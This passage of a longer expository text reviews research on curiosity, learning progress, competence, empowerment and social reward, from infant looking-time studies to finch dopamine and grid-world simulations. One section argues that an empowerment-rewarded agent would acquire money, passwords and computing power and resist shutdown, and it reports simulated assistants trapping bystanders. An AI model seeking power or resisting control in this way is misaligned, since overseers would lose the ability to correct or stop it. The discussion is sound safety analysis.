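Luck is harder to remove, because with 20 guesses in each period, the error on the random activity will typically rise or fall by about 14 percentage points by chance. These swings cancel out over time if a rise in error counts as negative progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for ignoring the sign, so that a rise is rewarded as much as a fall. This is reasonable because error often rises when the world has changed and there is something new to learn. But then the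 swings no longer cancel out, and the random activity gives an average reward of about 11 points per period indefinitely. A designer has to choose between an agent that avoids activities where it has started to do badly and one that is slightly too attracted to noise.

### Neither too simple nor too complex

Infants cannot report what interests them, so psychologists time how long they look. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of cartoon boxes. A screen in front of each box went up and down, sometimes revealing a toy. The chance of seeing the toy varied from 0 to 100% between boxes. Each sequence ran until the infant looked away for one second. A simple statistical model gave each event a surprise value by counting events, much as in the corner example.

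Infants were most likely to look away from events that were either very predictable or very surprising, and least likely when surprise was around 1.25 bits. The effect was small and only just significant (p = 0.049), and the analysis treated repeated looks by one infant as if they came from different infants, which tends to make results look stronger than they are. The pattern was stronger in a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes on the screen at once (p = 0.013). *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* (Wu, Blanchard and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in five monkeys that watched a similar display and got water every 1.5 seconds wherever they looked. The pattern is probably real, and it does not seem to be unique to humans.

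These experiments cannot distinguish a preference for learning progress from a preference for moderate surprise, although people often cite the result in support of learning progress. Moderate surprise often accompanies learning, because a half-understood sequence is partly predictable. But it can also occur without learning. If a toy is behind the screen half the time, at random, every lift of the screen gives exactly 1 bit of surprise, however long the infant watches. That is close to the value infants liked most, so an infant who simply preferred moderate surprise would stay interested even after there was nothing left to learn.

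### Toys that pass through walls

Very surprising events hold infants' attention when they break a rule the infants already know. In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) showed 110 infants aged 11 months either an apparently impossible event, such as a toy passing through a solid wall, or a nearly identical possible one. Afterwards, infants who had seen the impossible event learned about the toy more effectively and explored it more.

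The infants also handled the toys in ways that fitted what they had seen. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they banged a toy car that had seemed to go through a wall, and picked up and dropped one that had seemed to roll across a gap without falling. Perez and Feigenson (2022) report that infants who had watched a toy seem to pass through the wall mostly explored that toy, although infants seeking only novelty would have chosen a less familiar one. Perez and Feigenson also describe a 2017 experiment by Sim and Xu, in which 13-month-olds watched an experimenter draw balls from two boxes of mixed colours. The infants later spent more time reaching into the box from which the experimenter had, improbably, drawn balls of only one colour.

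A reward for surprise would explain why infants attend to a toy car that seems to pass through a wall or float in midair, but not why they bang the first and drop the second. Banging tests whether a car is solid and dropping tests whether it falls, so each action is a good way to get the information the infant is missing. However, a car that passes through a wall is both surprising and potentially very informative, so an experiment has to vary surprise and informativeness separately to find out which one matters.

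### Four corners at eight months

In *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (2020), Poli, Serino and colleagues showed eight-month-olds a shape that appeared in the centre of a screen for one second, vanished, and reappeared in one of the four corners for a second and a half. In some sequences it always reappeared in the same corner, and in others it did so 80% or 60% of the time. The team calculated the surprise and information gain of each appearance and compared them with how long each infant looked.

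Information gain predicted the infants' looking better than surprise or the general predictability of the sequence did. Infants looked longer when the shape appeared somewhere that gave them more information, and tended to look away when there was little left to learn from a sequence. In a later analysis that added infants from a second study, information gain still predicted looking time (p = 0.002), but surprise did not (p = 0.37). The infants had evidently learned something, because their eyes reached the shape about 180 milliseconds sooner when it appeared in its usual place.

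This is the best infant evidence for the theory, but it does not rule out novelty as the explanation. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* points out that in a task of this kind, most of the useful information comes in a shape's first few appearances. That is also when the shape is newest. The later analysis controlled for the number of previous appearances, which accounts for a steady decline in interest. But novelty usually fades steeply at first and then slowly, and so does information gain. Infants who were simply losing interest in a new shape would produce much the same curve.

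### From looking times to IQ scores

Some infants' looking follows information gain more closely than others'. De Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity in Early Childhood*, tested whether this difference was related to IQ at three and a half. They had eye-tracking data from 90 infants, including those in the 2020 study, and invited them back for the IQ test. Sixty children had usable results from both ages.

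Before the analysis, the team registered a plan to fit a straight line relating curiosity in infancy to IQ. That fit showed no relationship (p = 0.27). The team had meanwhile decided to use a flexible curve instead, which did show a relationship (p = 0.006) and accounted for 22% of the variation in IQ. The curve was nearly flat for most of the children and rose among those who had been most sensitive to information. When the team split the sample into thirds, only the top third, 20 children, showed a relationship. The team also departed from the plan by measuring how long infants looked instead of whether they looked away, and by removing one infant with an extreme score.

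De Boer and colleagues state that they settled all this before analysing the data, and they report that a straight line failed to fit. They suggest that curiosity acts as a boost, so that very curious infants gain from it while less curious ones lose nothing. That may be right, but a flexible curve can easily fit chance variation in a sample of 60 children. A less flexible curve, which the team tried as a check, was still significant but accounted for only 10% of the variation. Most of the families were middle-class, and in 93% of them at least one parent had a higher education, so the study could reveal little about children who were struggling. The result needs to be tested on a new group of children, with a curve that the researchers fix in advance. Even if it held up, it would not show that curiosity raises IQ, because infants who learn quickly may also be quicker to notice which events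 are informative.

### Hide and seek with four-year-olds

Older children can choose what to do, which is closer to what the theory describes. In *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) had 102 four-year-olds play hide and seek on a touchscreen. Three characters hid behind a long hedge, and children tapped where they thought the current one would come out. One character's hiding place was stable but imprecise, another's was precise but kept moving, and the third was in between. Children could switch characters whenever they liked, and got no reward for a good guess.

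The prediction error was the distance between the tap and the character, and learning progress was the fall in that distance from one turn to the next. When children switched, they tended to pick the character they had played with less, and the one with which a statistical model predicted they would improve more. The size of the expected error had no detectable effect on their choice. Poli, Meyer and colleagues had earlier found the same two influences in adults (*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*).

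The children's decisions to leave a character fit the theory less well. Those who got better at the game tended to stay while they were making progress, as the theory predicts. Those who did badly tended to stay with familiar characters and to leave when they were making progress. (The paper's wording of this result is inconsistent, but its coefficients and discussion agree.) The children played for about four minutes on average, and as a group they did not improve. Their errors were no smaller at the end of a run with a character than at the start. The "expected progress" that guided them was therefore mostly a quantity in the model, and its link with their choices was only modestly significant (p = 0.04). Poli and colleagues had not preregistered the analysis, and they excluded 15 children, about one in seven, for not playing enough with all three characters. These may well have been the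 children who explored least. The evidence for an effect of novelty was much stronger (p < 0.001).

### Monsters with unpredictable tastes

The clearest test in adults included a random activity. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, analysed data from 382 people who played an online game about four families of monsters. On each turn, players chose a family, saw one of its members, and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, one visible feature, such as the size of a flame, decided the answer. The next family also had an irrelevant feature, and in the hardest learnable family two features together decided the answer. In the last family, the answer was random. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players could choose freely for 250 turns, for a flat fee of $1.

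The experimenters told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families and said that a test would follow. They gave the other 186 no goal.

| Family | Share of turns, told to learn | Share of turns, no goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One feature decides | 21% | 33% |
| One feature decides, one is irrelevant | 19% | 21% |
| Two features decide jointly | 23% | 22% |
| Random | 37% | 23% |

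People who were trying to learn spent more time on the unlearnable family than on any other, much as people hoping for a bigger prize had kept going back to the random rooms. They presumably thought their poor scores meant they needed more practice. Despite the lost time, 45% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 28% of those with no goal. But that 28% learned everything there was to learn without being asked to, which is good evidence of intrinsic motivation.

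Ten and colleagues then modelled the choices. They assumed that a family's appeal depended on a person's recent score with it and on learning progress, measured as the change in score over the last 15 turns. Each person had their own weights for these two terms. The model with both terms described more than 70% of people better than a model with only one of them. People whose choices depended mainly on progress avoided the random family more than people who mainly chose families with low scores. In the first group, 64% mastered all three families, compared with 35% of the second.

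The paper concludes that humans are sensitive to learning progress, but a better fit shows only that progress affected people's choices, and the effect could go either way. The average weight on progress was barely above zero (0.08 without a goal and 0.06 with one), with a standard deviation of about 0.64. The weight must have been negative for a great many people, who moved on from a family just as they were getting better at it. Fifteen guesses are also a noisy basis for measuring progress. On a random two-way choice, success rates in the first and second halves will typically differ by about 25 percentage points through luck alone. The experiment therefore shows that some adults seek progress and benefit from it, but not that humans seek it by default.

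### Is the information rewarding?

If information is rewarding to children, their brains' reward regions should respond to it. *Neural responses to state curiosity in young children* (Ziv, Ellwood-Lowe and colleagues, 2026) tested this in children aged five to eight. The children saw unfamiliar animals three at a time and ranked them by how excited they were to learn about each one. They then lay in a scanner and listened to 12-second stories about where each animal lived and what it ate.

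The 60 children who took the memory test afterwards were better at recognising animals they had been curious about and at remembering where these lived, but not at remembering what they ate. In the 51 children with usable scans, curiosity made no difference to activity in the three areas the team had named in advance: the hippocampus, which is important for memory, a network that directs attention, and the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. When the team looked at the whole brain, they found more activity for the preferred animals in several other places, including the putamen, another part of the striatum.

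The negative result for the nucleus accumbens is not decisive, because Ziv and colleagues scanned the children only while they were hearing the answers. In adults, one well-known experiment found that curiosity affected reward regions while people waited for an answer, but not when it came. For now, the idea that children's brains process information as a reward rests mainly on behavioural evidence.

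An infant may look at something for a long time because she wants to know more about it, but looking time also depends on how bright or distinctive the display is and how long she takes to absorb it. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* reports that psychologists still disagree about whether visual features alone could explain why infants look longer at impossible events.

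Liquin (2026), in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, ran three experiments with 419 adults. In one, people read trivia questions and were told that seeing each answer would require either 15 or 60 key presses. They were about equally curious in both cases (average ratings of 3.53 and 3.56 out of 7), but the effort required did affect whether they sought the answer when they could decline the work. People can evidently stop looking for an answer while still curious about it, so an infant who turns away from a screen may be tired rather than satisfied.

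Some direct evidence also goes against the idea that children's curiosity leads them to what they learn best. Lancaster University's *New paper on curiosity and word learning in infants* reports that children just under two learned new words equally well whether they chose what to hear about or had it chosen for them. If toddlers steer towards what they are ready to learn, choosing should help. It might not help when all the words are about equally hard, since a child seeking learning progress would then gain nothing by choosing. But most claims for the value of curiosity in education assume that choice helps fairly generally.

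Finally, none of the infants in these experiments were newborns. By eight months, a baby has had many chances to learn that finding things out leads to food and comfort. Hull could have explained her interest in information as secondary reinforcement, and looking times at that age cannot rule this out. The monkeys that kept opening a door to look outside are still better evidence on that point than any of the infants.

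### Does an answer end curiosity?

Both versions of the theory predict that curiosity about a particular thing ends once the learner has nothing more to learn about it. A machine with such a reward would not necessarily settle down, though, and work from Columbia University suggests that people do not. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Satisfying Our Curiosity Makes Us More Curious, Not Less* (2026), the neuroscientists Yaniv Abir and Daphna Shohamy describe how 5,831 volunteers read trivia questions and practical tips online. For each question, people could wait for the answer or skip it, and the time they were willing to wait was used to measure their curiosity. Those who waited rated how satisfying the answer was. After a satisfying answer, they became more curious about related questions that followed.

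The prediction-error formula predicts this result if a good answer works as a reward. The reward raises the learned value of that kind of question, much as juice raises the value of the light that comes before it. The answer removes the reason to ask the same question again but makes related questions more attractive. Shohamy compares the result to following links from one online article to the next, although the study did not test browsing. The ratings measured satisfaction, not how much anyone had learned, so a pleasing answer that taught very little might have the same effect.

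If an artificial agent were rewarded for information or learning progress, the reward from each topic would run out, but the agent could always earn more by asking a related question.

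## Competence and control over the environment

A toddler who already knows what a light switch does may still flick it twenty times. Information gain and learning progress don't explain this, because the toddler has nothing left to learn. Robert White's idea of competence might explain it, since it is about what someone can do rather than what they know. But researchers use "competence" to mean at least three things: having an effect at all, getting better at a skill, and having many options open.

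A designer could reward a robot for having effects on its environment, for improving its skills or for gaining options, and the robot would behave differently in each case. Suppose a woman is locked in a room with a piano. She can have an effect at once by thumping the keys, which takes no skill. If she practises for a month, she plays better, though she makes no more noise than on the first day. If someone then pushes the door key under the door, she has more options even if she stays. In her place, a robot rewarded for effects would keep thumping, one rewarded for improvement would practise, and one rewarded for options would go after the door key, though it might never use it.

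Self-determination theory, which Ryan and Deci developed, treats competence as a single need. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, start from an earlier analysis that found four meanings of the word in the theory's own texts: causing something to happen, using a skill, doing a task well, and gaining skill. They then look for formulas in computer science that fit. For causing something to happen, which White called effectance, they suggest:

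reward = size of the change ÷ √(number of visits to the new state)

Only features of the scene that the agent's actions can affect count toward the change. The reward shrinks with each visit, so the toddler should eventually tire of the switch. This fits White's original account, in which an effect had to be new to be satisfying, though recent versions of self-determination theory leave that condition out.

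A reward for doing a task well is the negative of the distance between the result and the goal. A dart that lands 10 centimetres from the bullseye scores −10 whether the thrower's last dart was 5 centimetres out or 50. A reward for gaining skill, such as learning progress, would be much higher if the last dart was 50 centimetres out.

### The ribbon and the mobile

In 1969 the psychologists Carolyn and David Rovee tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the cot, so that kicking made the mobile move. Babies a few months old tend to kick more in this arrangement, and the usual explanation is that seeing the mobile move rewards the kicking.

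In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) repeated the experiment with motion-capture cameras and 16 babies aged three to four months. At first the mobile hung still. Then an experimenter turned it, taking care not to match the baby's movements. Next, the team tied one of the baby's feet to the mobile with ribbons for up to six minutes, so that bigger kicks turned it faster. Finally, they removed the ribbons.

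When the experimenter turned the mobile, the babies moved their feet 34% less than before. In the first minute with the ribbons on, they moved the connected foot about 6.4 metres, and 10.1 metres in their most active minute. They kept up that rate, at 10.3 metres a minute, after the team had removed the ribbons and the mobile had stopped.

Sloan and colleagues think these results count against the usual explanation, because the babies went still when the mobile first turned and kept kicking after it stopped. Neither observation rules that explanation out. A reward that comes regardless of what a baby does gives it no reason to kick, and animals commonly keep pressing a lever for a while after the food stops. The last phase, when the mobile no longer turned, lasted only about a minute and a half.

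So the babies evidently noticed that they were in control, but they may have liked the spinning rather than the control. A better test would offer the same spinning with and without control and see which the baby preferred. *What AI researchers can learn from children's learning*, an article on the child development blog BOLD, reports that infants and children in laboratory studies prefer outcomes that depend on their own actions.

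The cameras were more useful for showing how babies find out. The team looked for the point at which each baby's movement sped up most. Every recording has such a point, so the size of the jump is what matters. One boy suddenly almost doubled his rate about 95 seconds after the ribbons went on, while one girl was still speeding up gradually after six minutes. The traditional test, which only checks whether kicking passes a cut-off, would have put them in the same class. The team sorted the babies who passed that cut-off into early, middle and late discoverers, and the early ones had the biggest jumps. With fewer than 16 babies in all three groups, these may not be distinct types.

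Pauses seem to have helped babies discover that they were moving the mobile. With the ribbons on, a typical burst of movement lasted 3.2 seconds and a typical pause 2.3 seconds. A baby who kicks without stopping can't tell whether she is turning the mobile or it is turning by itself, but if it stops whenever she stops, she has good evidence that she is the cause. Sloan and colleagues describe the sudden jump as the emergence of conscious agency, but we can't tell from kicking what a baby is aware of. Fujihira and Taga (2023) say in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy* that it is still unclear how infants come to act on such connections.

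### Finches that practise alone

Researchers have studied zebra finches for evidence of how a brain could reward competence. A young male memorises his father's song, then babbles and practises until his own resembles it, at about three months old. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice* (2025) describes birds practising alone in soundproof rooms, with nobody to feed or praise them for it.

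*Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which adult finches heard false mistakes in their own song. As a bird sang, a computer played a 50-millisecond sound over one chosen syllable in slightly under half of its renditions. Of the 125 midbrain neurons the team recorded, 17 responded to these apparent mistakes. Their firing dropped by 75% on average just after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was undistorted, their firing rose by 77% at the moment when the distortion would have come. The team traced connections from 14 of the 125 neurons to Area X, a region that finches need for learning song, and 13 of those 14 responded to the apparent mistakes.

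The prediction-error formula accounts for most of this if song quality replaces juice as the reward. If a clean syllable scores 1 and a distorted one 0, a bird whose syllable is distorted half the time should expect 0.5, so a clean rendition produces an error of +0.5. If the syllable is distorted only a fifth of the time, the bird should expect 0.8, and a clean rendition produces an error of only +0.2. When ten birds were tested at roughly these two rates, firing after clean renditions rose by 67% and 22%, respectively.

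Distorted renditions fit less well. The errors should have been −0.5 and −0.8, but the drops in firing were about the same size (59% and 63%), perhaps because a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero. Dips in dopamine neurons' firing also scale only weakly with the error when the reward is juice.

While the birds were silent, the team played them distorted and clean recordings of their own songs. The neurons responded no differently to the two, which suggests that they had paused during singing because the noise spoiled the bird's own performance, not simply because it was unpleasant.

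These birds were adults that already knew their song. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) instead followed six young males from day 61 to day 100 and measured dopamine in Area X as the birds learned to sing. They scored each rendition of a syllable by how close it came to the bird's adult version, compared with the previous 11 renditions. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Over the next several hundred renditions, the syllables shifted towards the variants that had come with more dopamine.

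Young finches end up copying their father's song, which counts against a possible circular explanation of this result. If dopamine rose at random and reinforced whatever the bird had just sung, the song would drift towards those variants, which would then look closer to the adult version in hindsight. But random reinforcement would not bring the song closer to the father's.

Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, studied the same stage of learning. According to Duke Today, dopamine rose whenever a young bird practised, however badly, and rose more when he sang well for his age. The team also gave birds drugs that blocked the action of dopamine or of acetylcholine, a chemical that helps release dopamine. Those birds still sang a lot but hardly improved.

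That last result matters for any theory of a competence drive because it separates the urge to practise from the signal that makes practice effective. If dopamine in this region made singing enjoyable, blocking it should have made the birds sing less. The signal also remains useful after the song is learned. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) suppressed dopamine signalling at the start of adult birds' song sequences, and the songs gradually deteriorated.

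The finch's reward function is partly learned. The tendency to copy seems innate, but what counts as a good performance depends on which adult the bird heard. *Correctness is its own reward* argues more generally that anyone who learns a skill without outside reward has to construct a reward function from an internal picture of doing it well.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to people. John Pearson, who worked on the Duke study, thinks it does apply, because every animal with a backbone has dopamine and basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. In *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) also see a structural match between the birds' song circuits and the human brain regions that control the voice.

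The human evidence is indirect. Scalp electrodes pick up a characteristic signal when people make mistakes in speech or music, and *Neural markers of errors as endophenotypes in neuropsychiatric disorders* sets out a theory in which a dip in dopamine causes it, but the electrodes do not measure dopamine. The finch evidence also covers only part of human competence, because it shows how a brain can practise towards a target it already has. A finch learns one song from one model, whereas a person can take up the cello at forty and decide what counts as playing it well.

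### Mice with nothing to do

Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, studied behaviour with no apparent goal. They let 14 mice wander around a dark, empty arena and used software to divide their movements into 37 recurring units, such as turning or rearing up, most lasting less than a second. Dopamine in one part of the striatum rose and fell throughout, by about as much as when a mouse came across an unexpected chocolate chip. If a movement coincided with a large burst of dopamine, the mouse made that movement more often over the next few minutes.

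To test whether dopamine was the cause, the team used light to release it whenever a mouse made a chosen movement. Some mice made that movement more often and continued to do so in later sessions without the light, but others did not learn.

The size of a dopamine burst had no relation to how well the mouse had carried out the movement, which is evidence against the idea that mice enjoy their own competence. Markowitz and colleagues infer that dopamine probably doesn't reflect the quality of performance here, unlike in birdsong, and they don't yet know what sets its level. It might reflect the difference between what the mouse expected to sense and what it sensed, which would make it closer to curiosity.

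*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* treats the experiment as strong support for the view that dopamine drives learning even without external reward. This may well be true of people too, since they have the same basic circuit. But the light method requires genetically altered neurons, so the test is hard to run on people.

### Empowerment

Rewards for having an effect or for improving depend on what an agent does. Empowerment depends on what it could do. The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. It is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and their outcomes:

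empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of H(outcome) − H(outcome given action)

H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome when they don't know which action the agent took, and the second is their uncertainty when they do. The difference is how much knowing the action reduces the observer's uncertainty. An agent can change this difference by taking some actions more often than others, and empowerment is the largest difference it can achieve.

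| Situation | H(outcome) | H(outcome given action) | Empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four buttons open four different doors | 2 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Four buttons all open the same door | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Four buttons open three doors, because two do the same thing | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| Four buttons do nothing to a screen that shows one of 16 pictures at random | 4 | 4 | 0 bits |
| A screen stays on its channel, or jumps at random to one of 15 others if the agent presses a button | 2.95 | 1.95 | 1 bit |

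With three doors, the agent reaches the maximum of 1.58 bits by opening each door a third of the time. If it pressed all four buttons equally often, it would open one door half the time, and the information would be only 1.5 bits.

The screen of random pictures is a noisy television, but the agent's choice doesn't affect the picture, so the agent has zero empowerment and no reason to watch. Burda's version, in which the agent can change the channel, gives it 1 bit of empowerment, the same as an ordinary light switch. Adding more random channels would not increase this.

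The measure can also cover several steps. A robot that moves one square north, south, east or west can reach nine different squares in two moves from the middle of a large room, which gives it a score of 3.17 bits. In a corner, where walls block some of its moves, it can reach six, for a score of 2.58 bits. A robot rewarded for a higher score would therefore leave the corner without anyone telling it to. Large environments have too many sequences of actions to check them all, so programmers must approximate the measure.

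Unlike the curiosity rewards, empowerment doesn't fade with experience. A light switch still provides 1 bit of empowerment after a thousand flicks. But the agent gets this reward whether or not it flicks the switch, so empowerment is a poor explanation of why a toddler keeps flicking it.

### Thirty thousand alchemists

In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) examined whether people like having options, using the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time. About 1.3% of the possible pairs make something new, up to a total of 720 elements. The game offers no prizes. The data covered 29,493 players, who made an average of 158 attempts and found 51 elements.

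Brändle and colleagues define the empowerment of an element as the number of others it can help to make, which is simpler than the measure in bits. "Human" can help to make 83 elements and "alien" only one. For a player who knew the game perfectly and owned every ingredient, one combination with "human" could have 84 distinguishable results, counting failure, which corresponds to about 6.4 bits. One combination with "alien" could have two, which corresponds to 1 bit.

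Players were more likely to use a new element immediately, and to keep playing after finding it, if it led to many others. Successful combinations in themselves made players slightly more likely to stop. In a model of their choices, empowerment had a weight of 0.38 and a preference for little-used elements had a weight of 0.22. The largest weight, 1.76, was for reusing elements they had just used, partly because the game leaves those elements on the screen.

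Players can't see which elements lead where, so the researchers estimated their intuitions with neural networks trained on word meanings and part of the game. To check that intuitions mattered, they ran two smaller versions of the game with paid volunteers. Both had the same underlying rules, but 97 people saw ordinary names and pictures, while 98 saw nonsense names and scrambled pictures. Empowerment had a weight of 0.30 in the ordinary version and −0.05 in the scrambled one. People evidently need to know something about the world before they can tell which options will lead to more.

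The effect may be smaller than the main weight suggests. A combination can only be empowering if it works, so players may have been picking pairs that looked likely to work. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful pairs only with other successful pairs, and failures only with other failures, the weight was 0.08, still clearly above zero. That analysis used the game's true rules instead of the estimated intuitions, so the two weights are not strictly comparable.

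The study is good evidence that people consider future options when they explore, but weaker evidence that they want options for their own sake. Someone who wants to collect as many elements as possible will value "human" as a means to that end, and the volunteers had an extra reason to do so because they were paid for each new element. "Human" may also be more interesting to play with than "alien".

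### Rewarding options means rewarding power

That difference matters for safety because options are useful for almost any purpose. Suppose a robot can go left into a single room or right into a corridor with three more rooms, and its goal is placed in one of the four at random. Going right is correct three times out of four. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli which similarly found that, under most reward functions, reinforcement-learning agents do better by keeping more choices available.

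An agent rewarded for empowerment seeks options for their own sake, whereas an agent with an ordinary goal keeps them open as a means and can stop once it reaches the goal. Money, passwords and computing power increase what the empowerment-driven agent can bring about, so acquiring them earns reward even if it never uses them. Being switched off is about the worst outcome for it, because every action then has the same result and its empowerment is zero. A designer who chose this reward to avoid the noisy television problem would therefore give the agent a lasting reason to resist control.

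The danger depends on how far ahead the agent plans and what it can access. A robot that looks two moves ahead on a grid will avoid corners and do little else. The objection is much more serious for a capable agent that plans over months and can access bank accounts and other computers.

One reply is to reward an agent for people's empowerment instead of its own. Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed this in 2020, and Vivek Myers and colleagues developed a version in 2024. A helper with this reward would clear boxes out of a corridor without having to work out where the person was going. It would also have some reason to leave its off switch alone, since a person who can use the switch has one more option. But people don't always want more options, and a helper that preserves all of them may be little use to someone who needs to pursue one quickly. The helper's behavior would also depend on whose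 options it counts.

### What happens to bystanders

Yang and colleagues tested this with simulated agents on a five-by-five grid. An assistant helped a user while a bystander on the same grid pursued its own goals. Boxes and walls could block either of them. The team trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment over the next three moves, and others to infer the user's goal and help with that. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with its empowerment when the assistant moved at random. They measured the information for the agents' actual behavior, not the maximum. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with the random assistant.

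| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had any reason to harm the bystander, but their reward did not account for its interests. In one layout, an assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it did not help the user.

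Assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user, probably because it was in the way. Assistants that increased the user's empowerment had less reason to do this, because their calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random. In this test, rewarding human empowerment was safer for bystanders than the more familiar approach of inferring what the user wants, especially when the assistant was powerful. But the definition counts even a slight loss, so the percentages measure how often bystanders lost out, not how badly. The test also used simulated people on tiny grids, which are very different from an office or a hospital.

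The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original reward had left the bystander worse off. The bystander gained in 52% of them and saw no significant change in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum counted the two people equally, but a designer could choose other weights, and the definition of empowerment doesn't determine how much help a user should give up for the sake of a stranger's options.

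## Social reward in infants and in the brain

An assistant rewarded for widening someone's options can help that person without wanting their company or caring what they think of it. People who help others usually want their company and care what they think too. Researchers call several different wants "social reward", and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

A man who visits his sister in hospital may want her company, a response to what he does (such as her laughter at his jokes), and his family's approval for going. Out of concern for her welfare, he may also want her to get well. These wants normally go together, but if the hospital sends her to a clinic abroad and she recovers there without him, that satisfies only his concern. If he wanted only her company, he would have a reason to oppose the transfer.

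Babies seek company and responses in their first months. Good evidence that they feel concern for others comes mainly from the second year, and good evidence that they want approval comes from about the second birthday.

### Faces and responses

In 1975 Carolyn Goren and her colleagues moved head-shaped boards in front of 40 newborns, whose median age was nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a board with a drawn face than one with scrambled features or none. They had hardly had time to associate faces with milk, so Hull's theory does not easily explain this preference. Other researchers later found that newborns also prefer patterns that look nothing like a face if more of the elements are in the top half. Humans may have evolved only a crude rule that usually picks out faces.

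A newborn who follows a face with its eyes does not necessarily enjoy it, because unpleasant things also attract attention. Newborns' distress is equally hard to interpret. According to Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, newborns get more upset at another newborn's cry than at their own, and some psychologists consider this a primitive form of empathy. But if the baby simply finds the noise unpleasant, blocking the sound would relieve its distress as much as comforting the other child would.

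The still-face experiment, which Edward Tronick and his colleagues devised in the 1970s, tests whether babies want a response. A mother plays with her baby as usual, then looks at the baby with a blank face for two or three minutes, then plays again. Babies a few months old typically try to win her back by smiling or making sounds. When this fails, they look away, and many become upset. The mother stays present throughout, so the babies aren't reacting to the loss of her company.

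But the baby has also lost a moving, talking face, which is interesting in itself. Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen reported a cleaner test in 1985. Babies of about two months and their mothers saw each other over closed-circuit television. The researchers then replayed an earlier recording of the mother, so the baby saw the same smiles at the wrong moments. The babies turned away and looked unhappy. Later attempts to repeat this at the same age gave mixed results.

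Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West (2003) showed that responses also change what babies do. Thirty mothers played with their babies, who were about eight months old, and for ten minutes followed instructions through headphones. Half had to smile, move closer and touch the baby as soon as it made a sound. Each of the others did these things just as often, but on a schedule copied from a mother in the first group, so the timing didn't depend on her own baby's sounds. Only the babies who got prompt responses began to babble in more speech-like syllables, and they continued to do so for ten minutes after the instructions stopped. The mothers had responded without speaking, so the babies were not copying their speech.

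A prompt smile therefore works as a reward for babbling, in the sense that it changes what the baby does later. It isn't clear whether the baby likes being answered by a person or likes having an effect on anything, because the babies with the ribbon and the mobile also did more of whatever produced an effect. A fair comparison would need a mobile that responded as promptly as the mother did. Secondary reinforcement also remains a possible explanation at eight months.

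### Do babies prefer helpers?

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, reports the best-known evidence that babies care how others behave towards each other. Babies watched a wooden figure with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character then pushed it up, and another pushed it back down. When the babies could reach for one of the two characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. Babies also preferred a helper to a neutral character and a neutral character to a hinderer. Hamlin and colleagues concluded that judging others by their behaviour is probably a biological adaptation and may be a foundation for morality.

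Damian Scarf and colleagues objected in 2012 that the climber had bounced when it reached the top, and that babies might like whichever character was paired with the bouncing. When they made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that babies need to see what the climber wants. In her experiments, babies' preference for the helper depended on whether the climber looked towards the top of the hill, and bouncing did not explain it.

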